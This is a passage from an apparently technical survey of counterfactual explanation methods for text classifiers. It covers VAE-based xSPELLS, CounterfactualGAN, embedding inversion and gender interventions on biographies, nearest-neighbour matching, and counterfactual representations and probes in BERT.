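Some of the trouble in those examples arises before the vector is changed. Encoding a text and decoding it straight back should return the same text, but the VAE often fails to do this. Lampridis and colleagues measured the failure as a distance between word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily. The distance is 0 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they share no words. The average was 0.26 for the tweets and 0.59 for the film texts, so a film text typically loses a good part of its wording even when its vector is unchanged.

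Even these figures are probably too low for unseen text. Later experiments with xSPELLS excluded the texts to be explained from the VAE's training data, and the error rose to about 0.95 on both datasets. When the training data included those texts, the errors were 0.26 and 0.58, almost the same as in the original paper.

The number of dimensions adds to the problem. In a space of 500 dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart. Suppose the original's vector and the random points both follow a standard normal distribution in every dimension, which is what a VAE's training usually aims for. The typical distance between two of them is $\sqrt{2 \times 500} \approx 31.6$, with a spread of only about 1. The nearest of 600 random points will be about 28 or 29 away, only about a tenth closer than average. If xSPELLS's points behave like this, its "neighbours" are not very different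 from random texts, which makes the birds and brownies less surprising.

A better-trained VAE and a finer search would help with both of these, but would not remove the effect of the decoder, which writes from left to right and bases each choice on what it has already written. If the decoder gives "the" a probability of 51% as the opening word and "a" 49%, a tiny step can reverse that order, and the whole sentence may come out differently because everything later depends on the opening. Elsewhere, a long step may change nothing because the same word remains the most probable at every position. A VAE's training rewards rebuilding texts and packing the clouds, but has no term that makes the distance between two points match the number of words in which their texts differ.

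### A network that learns the move

*Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Robeer, Bex and Feelders, 2021) presents CounterfactualGAN, which trains a generator network to produce the altered embedding from a text's embedding and a target class. The generator does this in a single pass, without a new search for each text. A decoder then turns the altered embedding into words.

The encoder here, a small version of BERT, produces a vector of 512 numbers for each token rather than a single vector for the whole text, and the decoder converts each vector into a word separately. This makes large changes of word order less likely than with xSPELLS. Like whole-sentence methods, the method changes all positions together. Its generator is a transformer, which can coordinate a change at one position with changes at the others.

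Training has two phases. In the first, the encoder and decoder learn to rebuild texts from the dataset, and another network, the discriminator, learns to predict whether an embedding comes from a real text and which class the classifier would assign. The discriminator has to predict the class because the classifier takes finished text as input and so can't pass a gradient back to the generator. In the second phase, Robeer and colleagues freeze the encoder and decoder and train the generator to produce embeddings that the discriminator mistakes for those of real texts, while the discriminator keeps learning to tell them apart. This adversarial training makes the system a generative adversarial network (GAN).

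Let $z$ be the original embedding, $y$ its class and $y'$ the target class. The generator $G$ produces $z' = G(z, y')$ and then tries to undo its own change, $z'' = G(z', y)$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{tgt}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}}.$$

The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when $z'$ passes for a real text, and $L_{\text{tgt}}$ is small when the discriminator assigns $z'$ to the target class. The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ compares the result of the round trip with the original, both as embeddings ($z''$ against $z$) and as words. Requiring the generator to recover the original is meant to make it preserve whatever the class change doesn't concern. But unlike the formula of Wachter and colleagues, these losses include no term for the distance between $z$ and $z'$, so a large change adds no penalty as long as the generator can reverse it.

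After training, the system draws five candidate texts, runs them through the real classifier and returns the one whose output is closest to the target, even if none of the five is a successful counterfactual.

Robeer and colleagues compared CounterfactualGAN with four methods that delete or replace words. They explained three classifiers on each of three datasets: tweets scored for hate speech, film reviews, and SNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the film reviews, CounterfactualGAN's outputs matched the target class with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy averaged over classes) of 0.80 to 0.90, depending on the classifier, while the best competitor reached 0.65 to 0.70. On SNLI it scored only 0.46 to 0.53, and two of the word-editing methods did better for the BERT classifier. CounterfactualGAN came first in six of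 the nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

These scores are not flip rates. The researchers drew the target classes at random. If a draw could return the class a review already had, a method that changed nothing would score about 0.5 with two classes.

To judge naturalness, 196 native English speakers compared pairs of outputs and picked the one that a person was more likely to have written. They preferred CounterfactualGAN to each competitor on every dataset. On film reviews, for example, they preferred it to synonym and antonym replacement by 58% to 35%. Robeer and colleagues deliberately didn't ask them whether the text fitted the target class, since a classifier may rely on cues that people would never use.

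Some of the published candidates show what can go wrong. For "the movie has lots of dancing and fabulous music", one candidate only replaced "lots" with "loads". Another ended in "terrible music", a change any reader can understand. A third read "the movie has a loss of music and terrible music". For another review, a candidate ended mid-sentence after "there's no".

Robeer and colleagues also differ from most of the field in preferring outputs whose meaning is further from the original. They measured this distance as one minus the similarity between the two texts under a separate sentence encoder. They argue that readers have to notice a difference to learn from it, whereas adversarial attacks are designed to hide it. CounterfactualGAN had the largest distance in eight of the nine combinations, which would be a weakness by the usual standard of proximity. For the BERT classifier on film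 reviews, its distance was 0.41, about twice that of any competitor. The researchers leave open how large a distance is best for readers.

### Running an existing encoder backwards

Unlike the autoencoder methods, inversion can in principle start from any encoder, including the classifier's own. This is difficult because encoders come without decoders. BERT-style encoders learn to produce vectors useful for classifying or searching, and their training doesn't require the words to be recoverable from those vectors.

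John Morris, Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the words are often recoverable anyway. Their paper, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, treats the problem as one of repeated correction. A language model first learns to write a text from a vector alone, which yields a rough guess. The encoder then embeds this guess. If $e$ is the target vector and $\hat{s}_k$ the current guess, a second language model, the corrector, writes the next one:

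$$\hat{s}_{k+1} = \text{corrector}\big(\hat{s}_k,\ \text{enc}(\hat{s}_k),\ e,\ e - \text{enc}(\hat{s}_k)\big).$$

The last input is the difference vector, which gives the direction and size of the remaining error. In the two-dimensional example from the start, if the target is at (0, 1) and the first guess is text A at (0.3, 0.6), the difference is (−0.3, 0.4). The corrector was trained on many guesses, each with its difference vector and the correct text, so it has learned what kinds of edits tend to reduce the difference. The loop stops when the guess's embedding is close enough to the target or when the search reaches its compute limit.

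A decoder that works in one pass, like the one in xSPELLS, cannot check whether its text matches the target vector. The correction loop makes this check at every round, which requires running the encoder each time. Morris and colleagues reported that the loop recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

Thirty-two tokens make one or two sentences. Every vector in that test came from a real text, so some text matched it exactly. A counterfactual embedding may not match any text, in which case the loop can only produce text whose embedding approximates it.

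### Changing the gender of a biography

*Intervention Lens* applies this inverter to altered vectors. The recipe is to encode a text $s$, change its vector with some function $f$, and invert the result:

$$s' = \text{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\text{enc}(s))\big).$$

The texts are short biographies from the internet, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. Avitan and colleagues encoded them with GTR-base, a model built for text search, and averaged its word vectors into one vector per biography. They trained an inverter for texts of up to 64 tokens, first on passages from a question-answering dataset and then on the biographies. An inverter works only for the encoder it was trained on, so using another encoder would require training a new inverter.

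They tried three versions of $f$. LEACE erases gender by making the smallest linear change after which no linear classifier can predict gender from the vectors better than by always guessing the more common one. MiMiC converts one gender into the other. For example, it shifts and reshapes the vectors of men's biographies until their average and spread match those of women's biographies. MiMiC+ does the same, then pushes each vector further along the line between the two averages.

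None of these functions involves a classifier's decision. They move a vector to where the other group's vectors usually lie, so the resulting text illustrates what the encoder associates with gender. Explaining a decision would require replacing $f$ with a step across the classifier's boundary, like the step from $z$ to $z'$ in the two-dimensional example, and inverting the classifier's own encoder. The experiments are still the best available evidence of how wording changes when an inverter receives an altered vector.

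Changing the vector changed the gender that readers perceived. When MiMiC turned women's biographies into men's, the share that raters judged to be about a man rose from 3% to 82%. In the other direction, the share judged to be about a woman rose from 10% to 86%.

The rest of the text changed too. Decoding one biography's unchanged vector produced text about a man with a doctorate in business administration whose research interests included data mining and information security. After MiMiC changed the vector, the text described a woman whose interests included e-health and patient satisfaction. In another biography, a male paediatrician certified by the "American Board of Pediatrics" became a woman certified by the "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics". Avitan and colleagues found that "Dr." often became "Ms." when they changed men's biographies into women's. Swapping pronouns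 and names from a list would not have produced these edits, which suggest that the encoder stores gender together with stereotypes about work.

To look for such patterns systematically, the researchers ranked words by how much changing the vector raised or lowered their frequency. They compared the counterfactuals with text decoded from the unchanged vectors, rather than with the original biographies, so that changes introduced by the inverter itself would mostly cancel out. Words such as "maternal" and "domestic" became more frequent when biographies were changed from male to female, while "enterprise" and "hardware" became less frequent. "Developer" and "managers" became more frequent when biographies were changed from female to male. The full lists also contain fragments like "kau" and ten-digit numbers, which probably come from the inverter. The ranking uses ratios and includes words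 that occur only five times, so some of the striking entries may be based on only a few biographies.

After erasure with LEACE, a linear classifier can no longer predict gender from the vector, but most of the decoded biographies were still gendered. Raters marked only 8% of the originally female texts and 4% of the originally male ones as unclear. An English biography almost always needs "he" or "she", so the inverter produced one even though the vector no longer determined which. For the women's biographies it mostly produced "he", and the share that raters took to be about a man rose from 11% to 66%.

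### How much of the meaning survives

Avitan and colleagues didn't score how well the rest of a biography's content survived, but they observe that the inverter sometimes changes numbers and places even when the vector is unchanged. In one example pair they showed raters, a woman who studied at the "Wimbledon School of Art" with Cecil Collins and Sybil Andrews became a man who studied at the "London College of Art" with Andrew Davies and Sybil Kennedy. The gist survives, but nearly every checkable fact is wrong. This is a serious fault in a counterfactual explanation, because the reader can't tell which differences come from changing the vector and which are the inverter's mistakes. Printing the plain inversion next to the counterfactual, as the researchers do in their appendix, is a simple way to help readers tell them apart.

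An experiment on predicting professions gives a rough measure of the loss. Classifiers trained on the original biographies predicted the right profession 86.4% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those trained on plain inversions. Some of that gap may come from the difference in style between the inverted texts and the real ones used for testing, but it suggests that inversion alone loses some information about a person's job.

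On fluency the evidence is mixed. GPT-2 gave the original biographies an average perplexity of 105, and about 50 to both the plain inversions and the counterfactuals. The inverter evidently replaces unusual phrasing with more predictable phrasing, which lowers perplexity without making the text any better. Human raters compared 100 pairs of original and counterfactual for each intervention and direction:

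| Intervention | More readable: original / counterfactual | Better grammar: original / counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, women's biographies | 55 / 16 | 36 / 16 |
| LEACE, men's biographies | 52 / 28 | 29 / 13 |
| MiMiC, woman to man | 71 / 21 | 37 / 6 |
| MiMiC, man to woman | 41 / 44 | 30 / 18 |
| MiMiC+, woman to man | 76 / 14 | 38 / 13 |
| MiMiC+, man to woman | 41 / 46 | 34 / 21 |

In the remaining pairs, raters saw no difference. Avitan and colleagues conclude that readability suffered only when women's biographies became men's, and that grammar did not suffer at all. But they tested whether raters preferred the original in more than half of *all* pairs, which counts every "same" verdict against the original. Where raters saw a difference in grammar, they favoured the original more often in all six comparisons, once by 37 to 6.

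The counterfactuals proved more useful as training data than as careful rewrites. Classifiers trained on the original biographies recognised professions at different rates for men and women, with an average gap of 14.3 percentage points. Adding the MiMiC+ counterfactuals reduced the gap to 10.6 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Deleting pronouns and other gender markers from the originals reduced the gap to 11.2, more than adding the LEACE or MiMiC counterfactuals did.

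## Using the nearest real text in place of a decoded one

A text taken from a corpus is never decoded, so it can't contain decoding errors like the one that turned the Wimbledon School of Art into the London College of Art. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, argue for explaining models with cases from their training data because such cases are plausible by definition and nobody has to trust a generative model in order to understand a classifier. A real review may still be clumsy or sarcastic, but those oddities come from its writer rather than the explanation method.

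### From cases to corpora

The idea comes from case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by looking up similar old ones. Keane and Smyth imagine an app that tells a party guest he is over the alcohol limit for driving. The app could explain this by showing him a similar person who was also over the limit, or the most similar person who was under it, called his nearest unlike neighbour. In their example, this neighbour is another 80 kg man who drank the same six units on an empty stomach, but over an hour and a half instead of an hour, so the guest learns that waiting would help.

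For text, let $D$ be the corpus, $x$ the original text, $f$ the classifier, $y'$ the target class and $d$ a distance between embeddings. The nearest unlike neighbour is

$$x_{\text{NUN}} = \arg\min_{x_i \in D,\; f(x_i) = y'} d\big(\text{enc}(x),\, \text{enc}(x_i)\big).$$

The condition $f(x_i) = y'$ selects texts by the classifier's prediction, so the retrieved text is always a valid counterfactual. Searching by true label doesn't guarantee this, and it probably fails more often than the classifier's overall error rate suggests, because the negative reviews closest to a positive one tend to sound positive, and these are the ones a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

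Searching by the classifier's predictions also works on an unlabelled corpus. But it can return a positive review that the classifier has mistaken for a negative one, which will puzzle a reader who doesn't know about the mistake. Brughmans and colleagues report that the What-If Tool, an interactive program for inspecting models, accepts such cases. NICE leaves them out, which requires true labels as well as predictions.

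The algorithm embeds every text in the corpus, keeps those that the classifier assigns to the target class, and returns the one closest to the text being explained. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) suggests this kind of search to extend nearest-neighbour counterfactuals to language models. The encoder processes the corpus once, in advance. Explaining a text then takes one more run of the encoder and one distance calculation per stored text. For 100,000 texts with 768 numbers each, the distances take about 77 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Every result passes the re-encoding check because the classifier has already processed the full text.

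The choice of encoder matters more than the speed. Poché and colleagues note that distances between raw inputs describe the data and contain little information about the model. Several researchers therefore measure distance in the classifier's last hidden layer, which in a text classifier is the sentence embedding that enters the head. Two reviews are then close if the head receives similar vectors for them, even if a reader would not call them similar. In an example from Poché and colleagues, a person may think two red, round objects are similar because of their colour when the model relies on their shape.

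### Where to centre the search

The formula ranks texts by their distance from the original, but the recipe of embedding, searching and selecting the closest embedding ranks them by their distance from an optimised counterfactual embedding $z'$. If we skip the filter on the predicted class, the recipe can return a text that doesn't flip the class, as happened with text A in the two-dimensional example.

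With the filter in place, the two searches can still disagree. For a linear head with weights $w$, the optimised point is $z' = z - \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ is the length of the step. Expanding the squared distance from $z'$ to a stored text $z_i$ with score $s_i$ gives

$$\lVert z_i - z' \rVert^2 = \lVert z_i - z \rVert^2 + 2\alpha s_i + \text{constant}.$$

So searching around $z'$ is the same as searching around the original with a penalty on texts that still score highly for the original class. It favours texts that the classifier places firmly in the target class, even if they are somewhat further from the original. One could rank the stored texts by the right-hand side directly, without a gradient search. If the head isn't linear, the optimised point could be more informative, but it could also end up far from every stored text.

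### One neighbour, many differences

The main objection to real neighbours is that they usually differ from the original in several ways at once. Suppose a classifier calls this review positive: "Lovely pasta and a friendly waiter, though we queued for a table." Its nearest unlike neighbour is "Bland pasta and a friendly waiter, and the room was too loud to talk." The second review criticises the pasta, adds a complaint about noise and drops the one about the queue. Any one of these differences, or any combination of them, could have changed the class, so there are seven possible explanations. The pair is as compatible with a classifier that reacts only to the word "loud" as with one that reacts to the description of the pasta, though most readers would blame the pasta.

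Keane and Smyth measured how common this problem is in tables. They called a counterfactual good if it differed from the original case in at most two features, and compared cases from different classes in 20 well-known datasets. In nearly all of the datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs were good. This figure overstates the shortage, because a case needs only one good counterfactual among thousands of candidates. When nearly equal numbers were treated as equal, about 11% of the cases in five datasets had at least one. These tables had at most a few dozen columns, and a paragraph can vary in many more ways.

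They adapted existing cases by finding a good pair whose first member resembled the case to be explained, then copying the one or two differing values from the pair's second member into that case. This raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual to about 40%, and to about 94% when they also tried values from other neighbours. But an adapted case is no longer a real one, and adapting a text would again depend on an editor or a language model.

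*Matching with Text Data* (2018) uses human judgments of how well two documents match, because the usual statistics for checking matches tend to miss meaningful differences between texts. Readers rated pairs from 0 to 10, and the average ratings from two samples of people correlated at 0.85. People evidently agree about overall similarity, but an overall rating doesn't show which difference between two texts changed the class.

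A larger corpus helps, but slowly. Suppose that reviews cover food, service, ambience and noise, that each can be good, bad or unmentioned, and that all combinations are equally common. One review in 81 then has exactly the right combination, with one aspect changed and the other three as in the original. A corpus of 1,000 reviews would contain about twelve of these. With ten aspects it is one in 59,049, and even those reviews would differ from the original in their dishes, length and wording. (As with xSPELLS, the nearest text may also be hardly nearer than the rest.)

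### A space built for matching

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) change the embedding space to try to find better neighbours in the same corpus. They ask how much a classifier's output would change if one concept in the text, such as the quality of the service, took another value. Their candidates are therefore reviews with the wanted value for service, whatever class the classifier gives them. The estimated effect is the classifier's output for the match minus its output for the original. Multiple differences between the texts are still a problem, because if the match also differs in its value for food, the estimate mixes two effects.

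Ordinary sentence embeddings also reflect details of a text that don't matter here. In a toy example by Gat and colleagues, the original review praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter. A good match is a review that praises the pizza, the cosy atmosphere and the service, since only the verdict on service has changed. But the two reviews share almost no words, so an ordinary encoder won't reliably place the pizza review closer to the original than one about a pleasant waiter and good lobster in an ugly room, which also changes the verdict on the decor.

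To train a better encoder, Gat and colleagues collect four groups of texts for each review:

- counterfactuals, which ChatGPT writes by changing only the chosen concept;
- valid matches, real reviews that agree with the original on the other concepts;
- wrong counterfactuals, in which ChatGPT has changed some other concept;
- invalid matches, real reviews that disagree on the other concepts.

Small classifiers predict the concepts in each text. They sort the real reviews into valid and invalid matches, and they catch supposed counterfactuals in which ChatGPT changed too much. The encoder then learns to place the four groups at increasing distances from the original, in the order of the list. For a group $X_+$ that should be nearer than another group $X_-$, the contrastive loss is

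$$-\log \frac{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{x_-} e^{s(x, x_-)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With $\tau = 0.1$, one text in each group and similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is 0.13 if the nearer text is the right one and 2.13 if it is the wrong one. The full objective has six such terms, as four groups form six pairs. ChatGPT takes part only in the training. At the time of explanation the method just looks up real reviews, which Gat and colleagues put at up to 1,000 times faster than generating a counterfactual.

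They tested the method on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten each review to change one concept. The true effect is the change in the classifier's output between the original review and the human rewrite. The error is the average of three distance measures between the true and estimated effects, taken over 24 concept changes and five sentiment models. A perfect estimate has an error of zero. The table gives the error when the estimate uses one counterfactual or match per review and when it averages over ten.

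| Source of the counterfactual | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small language model trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Match in the learned space | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match by ordinary sentence embeddings | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Match by an encoder trained to predict the star rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the wanted concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

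The learned space beat every other way of matching, but generated text had little more than half its error. Ordinary embeddings removed only about a tenth of the error of a random choice. When Gat and colleagues added the human rewrites to the candidates, the error of the learned space fell to 0.09. So the space can recognise an excellent counterfactual when the corpus contains one, and what the corpus lacked was excellent counterfactuals. (A rewrite shares most of its words with the original, so ordinary embeddings might find it too. The main comparison doesn't include that test.)

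With the original corpus as the candidates, encoders trained without one of the four groups did about as well as the full encoder. The full objective made a difference only after Gat and colleagues added human rewrites or wrong counterfactuals to the candidates. In another test, on tweets, where all candidates came from topics other than the original tweet's, the learned space was barely better than ordinary embeddings (0.59 against 0.62, where lower is better).

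Someone must also list the concepts for the learned space and say how they influence one another, and the space can hold only those concepts constant. This seriously limits its use for explaining a single decision, because the classifier may have reacted to something that nobody listed.

### What several neighbours can add

Averaging over ten matches helped every method in the table. Even the average of ten random reviews had a lower error (0.54) than the single best match by ordinary embeddings (0.59). Some matches describe better food than the original and some describe worse, and averaging partly cancels these accidental differences. In the learned space, the error fell until about 20 matches, then rose as less similar reviews joined the average. *CausalCite* (2023), which estimates the influence of scientific papers, also replaces unstable one-to-one matches with a weighted combination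 of several similar papers that gives closer matches more weight.

Averaging doesn't cancel every difference, though. If restaurants with good service usually have good food as well, most of the matches will praise the food, and adding more of them won't correct the estimate. An average also doesn't give the reader a counterfactual text to read. She could read all ten reviews and look for something that they share and the original lacks. This might work for the pasta and the noise if some of the negative neighbours mention quiet rooms. Gat and colleagues scored only the numerical estimates and didn't test whether readers can do this.

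### A reversal in 2026

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between matching and generation on a new benchmark, and matching performed better. They replaced the human rewrites with a simulation. Equations draw values for concepts such as a nurse's age, gender and department, and GPT-4o turns these values into a text of 300 to 350 words, following a template and a sketch of the person. To create the true counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and sketch. Other tasks in the benchmark concern diseases and job applications.

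The errors below are averages over three matches, on a scale similar to the one Gat and colleagues use. The last two columns show results for two of the five models being explained.

| Method | All models | DeBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match by an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Match by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Match by ordinary sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
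| Counterfactual written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The best method here is an encoder trained to predict the task's label, although the same kind of encoder did no better than chance with a single match on CEBaB. The method's advantage depends heavily on the model being explained. The matching encoder was a DeBERTa, and its error was by far the lowest when the classifier was also a DeBERTa trained on the same task. With GPT-4o, it was only slightly better than ordinary embeddings. This supports the advice to measure distance in the classifier's own space wherever that space is accessible.

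Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way people wrote the counterfactuals in CEBaB. Annotators made small edits, as language models do, and this resemblance raised the models' scores on the benchmark. In the simulation, a small edit can be wrong. In one printed pair, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also changes the department from psychiatry to intensive care, because the equations link the two. Gemini had information about which concepts could change as a result, but not the equations. The matches reflected the equations because they came from the same simulated population.

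The result does not show that human-written neighbours beat generated text, since GPT-4o wrote all the candidates. Toker and colleagues also did not include random matches or the learned space of Gat and colleagues. The reversal also depends on what one wants to know. A neighbour's extra differences can be part of the right answer if one is asking how the classifier would treat this nurse had the nurse been a woman all along, including any resulting changes in career. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier reacted to the word "male" needs a text in which the department stays the same.

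## Explaining with the counterfactual vector itself, without producing text

The classifier's head takes only the sentence embedding as input, so a counterfactual embedding can explain a prediction without being turned into text. For example, to measure how much a nurse's gender affected a prediction, one can change the part of the embedding that encodes gender, pass the result to the head, and compare the new prediction with the original. A counterfactual text would require a careful rewrite to change the nurse's gender and nothing else.

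Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, argue for this approach mainly because some counterfactuals have no natural wording. A biography of an abbess, for instance, has no male version that keeps every other fact. Even where a rewrite is possible, it requires human labour or a generative model. Working with the vector takes very few resources and avoids decoder errors.

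### Replacing one value of a concept

Lemberger and Saillenfest start from a vector $z$ of 768 numbers, which BERT computes for a text, and a concept with a few possible values, such as gender or the quality of a restaurant's service. They split the vector into two parts, $z_\parallel$ and $z_\perp$. The first lies in the directions in which the vector varies together with the concept (formally, the column space of their covariance). The second doesn't help a linear classifier predict the concept, by the theory behind the erasure method LEACE. A concept with $k$ values takes up at most $k-1$ directions, so for gender, which has two values here, $z_\parallel$ is a single number and the other 767 dimensions stay unchanged.

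The next step is to find a suitable new value for $z_\parallel$. Lemberger and Saillenfest take all training texts with the wanted concept value $c$ and fit a linear regression that predicts $z_\parallel$ from $z_\perp$. The counterfactual embedding keeps the original $z_\perp$ and takes the predicted value for the other part:

$$z'_\perp = z_\perp, \qquad z'_\parallel = A_c\, z_\perp + a_c.$$

In an invented example, both parts are single numbers. The average $z_\parallel$ is $0.5\,z_\perp + 1$ in women's biographies and $0.5\,z_\perp - 1$ in men's. A woman's biography at $z_\perp = 2$ and $z_\parallel = 2.3$ gets a male counterfactual that keeps $z_\perp = 2$ but has $z_\parallel = 0$. If the head's score for "nurse" is $z_\parallel + z_\perp - 3$, it falls from 1.3 to −1, and the prediction changes.

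For a concept with two values, $z_\parallel$ is parallel to the line between the two groups' average vectors. Moving along it therefore also changes anything else that differs on average between the groups, such as the job details that changed along with gender in the biographies from Avitan and colleagues.

### The link to Pearl's counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines a counterfactual using a model of how the data arise, in which each variable depends on its causes and on random noise. To find out what would have happened under a different cause, we infer the noise from what we observed, set the cause to its new value, and recompute everything that depends on it.

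Lemberger and Saillenfest build such a model for text vectors. The concept influences $z_\parallel$ but not $z_\perp$, the two parts are correlated, and the classifier's prediction depends on both. Within each group, the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution. The model has a separate noise term for each value of the concept, so a woman's biography determines the noise for "woman" but gives no information about the noise for "man". Pearl's procedure therefore produces a range of possible male counterfactuals, and their average is exactly the vector from the regression.

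In the invented example, the woman's biography lay 0.3 above the women's line, and the male version lost this surplus. It would have kept the surplus if both versions shared one noise term. Lemberger and Saillenfest reject a shared term because nothing about how people write texts justifies such a fixed geometric relation between the two vectors.

The derivation shows that the recipe is correct if BERT's vectors follow the model, but it can't show that they do. The claim that $z_\perp$ contains no trace of the concept also holds only for linear classifiers, so the experiments matter more than the derivation.

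### The synthetic test

To have true counterfactuals for comparison, Lemberger and Saillenfest built EEEC+, a set of 40,000 short texts generated from templates. Each text describes a person in one of five moods, and the person's name and pronouns indicate gender and one of three racial groups. Changing the gender turns "Heidi found her in an amazing situation" into "Hugh found him in an amazing situation". In the balanced version, mood is unrelated to gender and race. In a skewed version, 80% of the joyful texts but 20% of the others are about women (or, in the test for race, about Black Americans).

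A linear classifier predicted the mood. With balanced training data, it made the same prediction for the altered vector as for the rewritten text in 83% of cases, for both gender and race. With skewed data, this agreement fell to 72% for gender and 74% for race. A second classifier, which predicted gender or race itself, made matching predictions for the two in 91% to 95% of cases, so the intervention did change the intended concept.

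A method that leaves the vector unchanged might also reach 83% agreement, because many rewrites don't change the predicted mood. For comparison, the table gives the average distances Lemberger and Saillenfest report between the mood probabilities for different inputs, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different.

| Concept and training data | Rewritten text to altered vector | Rewritten text to original | Altered vector to original |
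|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender, skewed | 0.237 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race, skewed | 0.228 | 0.192 | 0.211 |

The intervention did not bring the probabilities appreciably closer to those of the rewritten text in any of the four settings, and with skewed data it moved them further away. The last column is better at estimating the *average* size of the effect in the skewed settings (0.280 against a true 0.225 for gender, 0.211 against 0.192 for race), but it misses most of the effect in the balanced settings. One can defend the method in the balanced settings, since the classifier has no systematic gender bias to find, and swapping Heidi for Hugh may shift the probabilities for reasons peculiar to those names. But on that defence, the altered vector measures a general tendency and doesn't predict what would happen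 to a particular text.

Lemberger and Saillenfest attribute the overestimates to a small share of poor counterfactuals. They ranked the texts by how closely the altered vector matched the vector of the rewritten text. For gender, the estimated and true effects had a correlation above 0.75 among the best-matched 66% of texts. This is weak support, because selecting texts with small errors tends to raise the correlation, and selecting them requires the true counterfactual.

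### The test against real rewrites

The classifier predicts one to five stars for CEBaB's restaurant reviews. The table shows how much the rating rose on average when an aspect changed from negative to positive. The last column comes from a simple matching method, which picks another real review with the same aspect values as the human rewrite.

| Aspect | Human rewrite | Altered vector | Matched real review |
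|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 | 1.87 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.46 |
| Ambience | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The altered vectors rank food first and noise last, as the rewrites do, but here the matched reviews come closer to the rewrites on all four aspects. For changes from positive to "not mentioned", the altered vectors come closer on all four. Across the twelve changes that Lemberger and Saillenfest report, each method comes closer six times.

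Three distances were used to compare the estimated and true effects for single reviews. The altered vectors had lower errors than matching for the size of the effect (0.41 against 0.49) and for size and direction together (0.71 against 0.81). For direction alone, their error was slightly higher (0.87 against 0.83), and random guessing scored 1.00. Matching was also at a disadvantage because it relied on a classifier that recognised the aspects correctly only 68% of the time. The average error of the altered vectors over the three distances is 0.66. In tests by Gat and colleagues, which used the same kind of reviews but other classifiers, text from a language model reached about 0.3.

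So the vectors give a rough estimate, with little compute, of how a concept affects a classifier on average, but a poor estimate of how it affects the classification of an individual text. The audit of a profession classifier suits this method because it looks for patterns across many texts. Lemberger and Saillenfest swapped gender in the vectors of about 98,000 test biographies and looked for errors that the swap corrected. Of the men's biographies that the classifier correctly labelled "interior designer" after the swap, it had labelled 38% "architect" before. They recovered eight of the ten most affected pairs of professions that an earlier audit had found by swapping gendered words in the texts.

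### What a probe can read and what a model uses

Researchers were changing vectors and observing the model's response before they applied the method to explaining classifiers. The method arose from a dispute about probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property of a text from a model's internal vectors. An accurate probe shows that the property is present in the vectors, but the model may not use it.

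Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested this with ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "was" if only the dog falls and "were" if both the boy and the dog fall. They trained probes to predict a sentence's grammatical structure from the vectors in one layer of BERT. They then changed the vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output matched one of the two readings, and ran the rest of BERT on the changed vectors. This is Wachter and colleagues' search with a probe in place of the classifier and no distance term.

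Altering vectors with a probe that predicts the distance between two words in the sentence's dependency tree changed BERT's predictions as grammar requires. Vectors altered towards the "both fall" reading made plural verbs more probable, significantly so in layers 6 to 14 and some other layers. A probe for each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, none of the probes had a consistent effect, although all of them could recover the structure accurately. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model may not use syntax, but admitted that they could not prove it.

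A year later, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) showed in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that this caution was justified, because BERT stores the same grammatical information more than once. They estimated how much each half of a vector reveals about a word's depth in the syntax tree. In the question-answering model, the halves scored 2.7 and 2.8 units and the whole vector scored 2.8, so the two halves held nearly the same information about depth. A probe may learn to read one copy while the model uses the other, in which case altering the copy the probe reads has no effect. They therefore hid random parts of the vector while training the probe, which forces it to rely on every copy. With these probes, the question-answering model did respond to altered syntax. Two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another still didn't, and their probabilities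 never moved by more than one percentage point.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, replaced the gradient search with geometry. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the verb must agree with "skater", because it stands outside the relative clause "the officers love". Their method, AlterRep, finds eight perpendicular directions $w_i$, each of which separates words inside a relative clause from words outside. Let $c_i$ be the vector's coordinate along $w_i$ (taken with length 1), and $h_N$ whatever remains of the vector $h$. The two counterfactuals are

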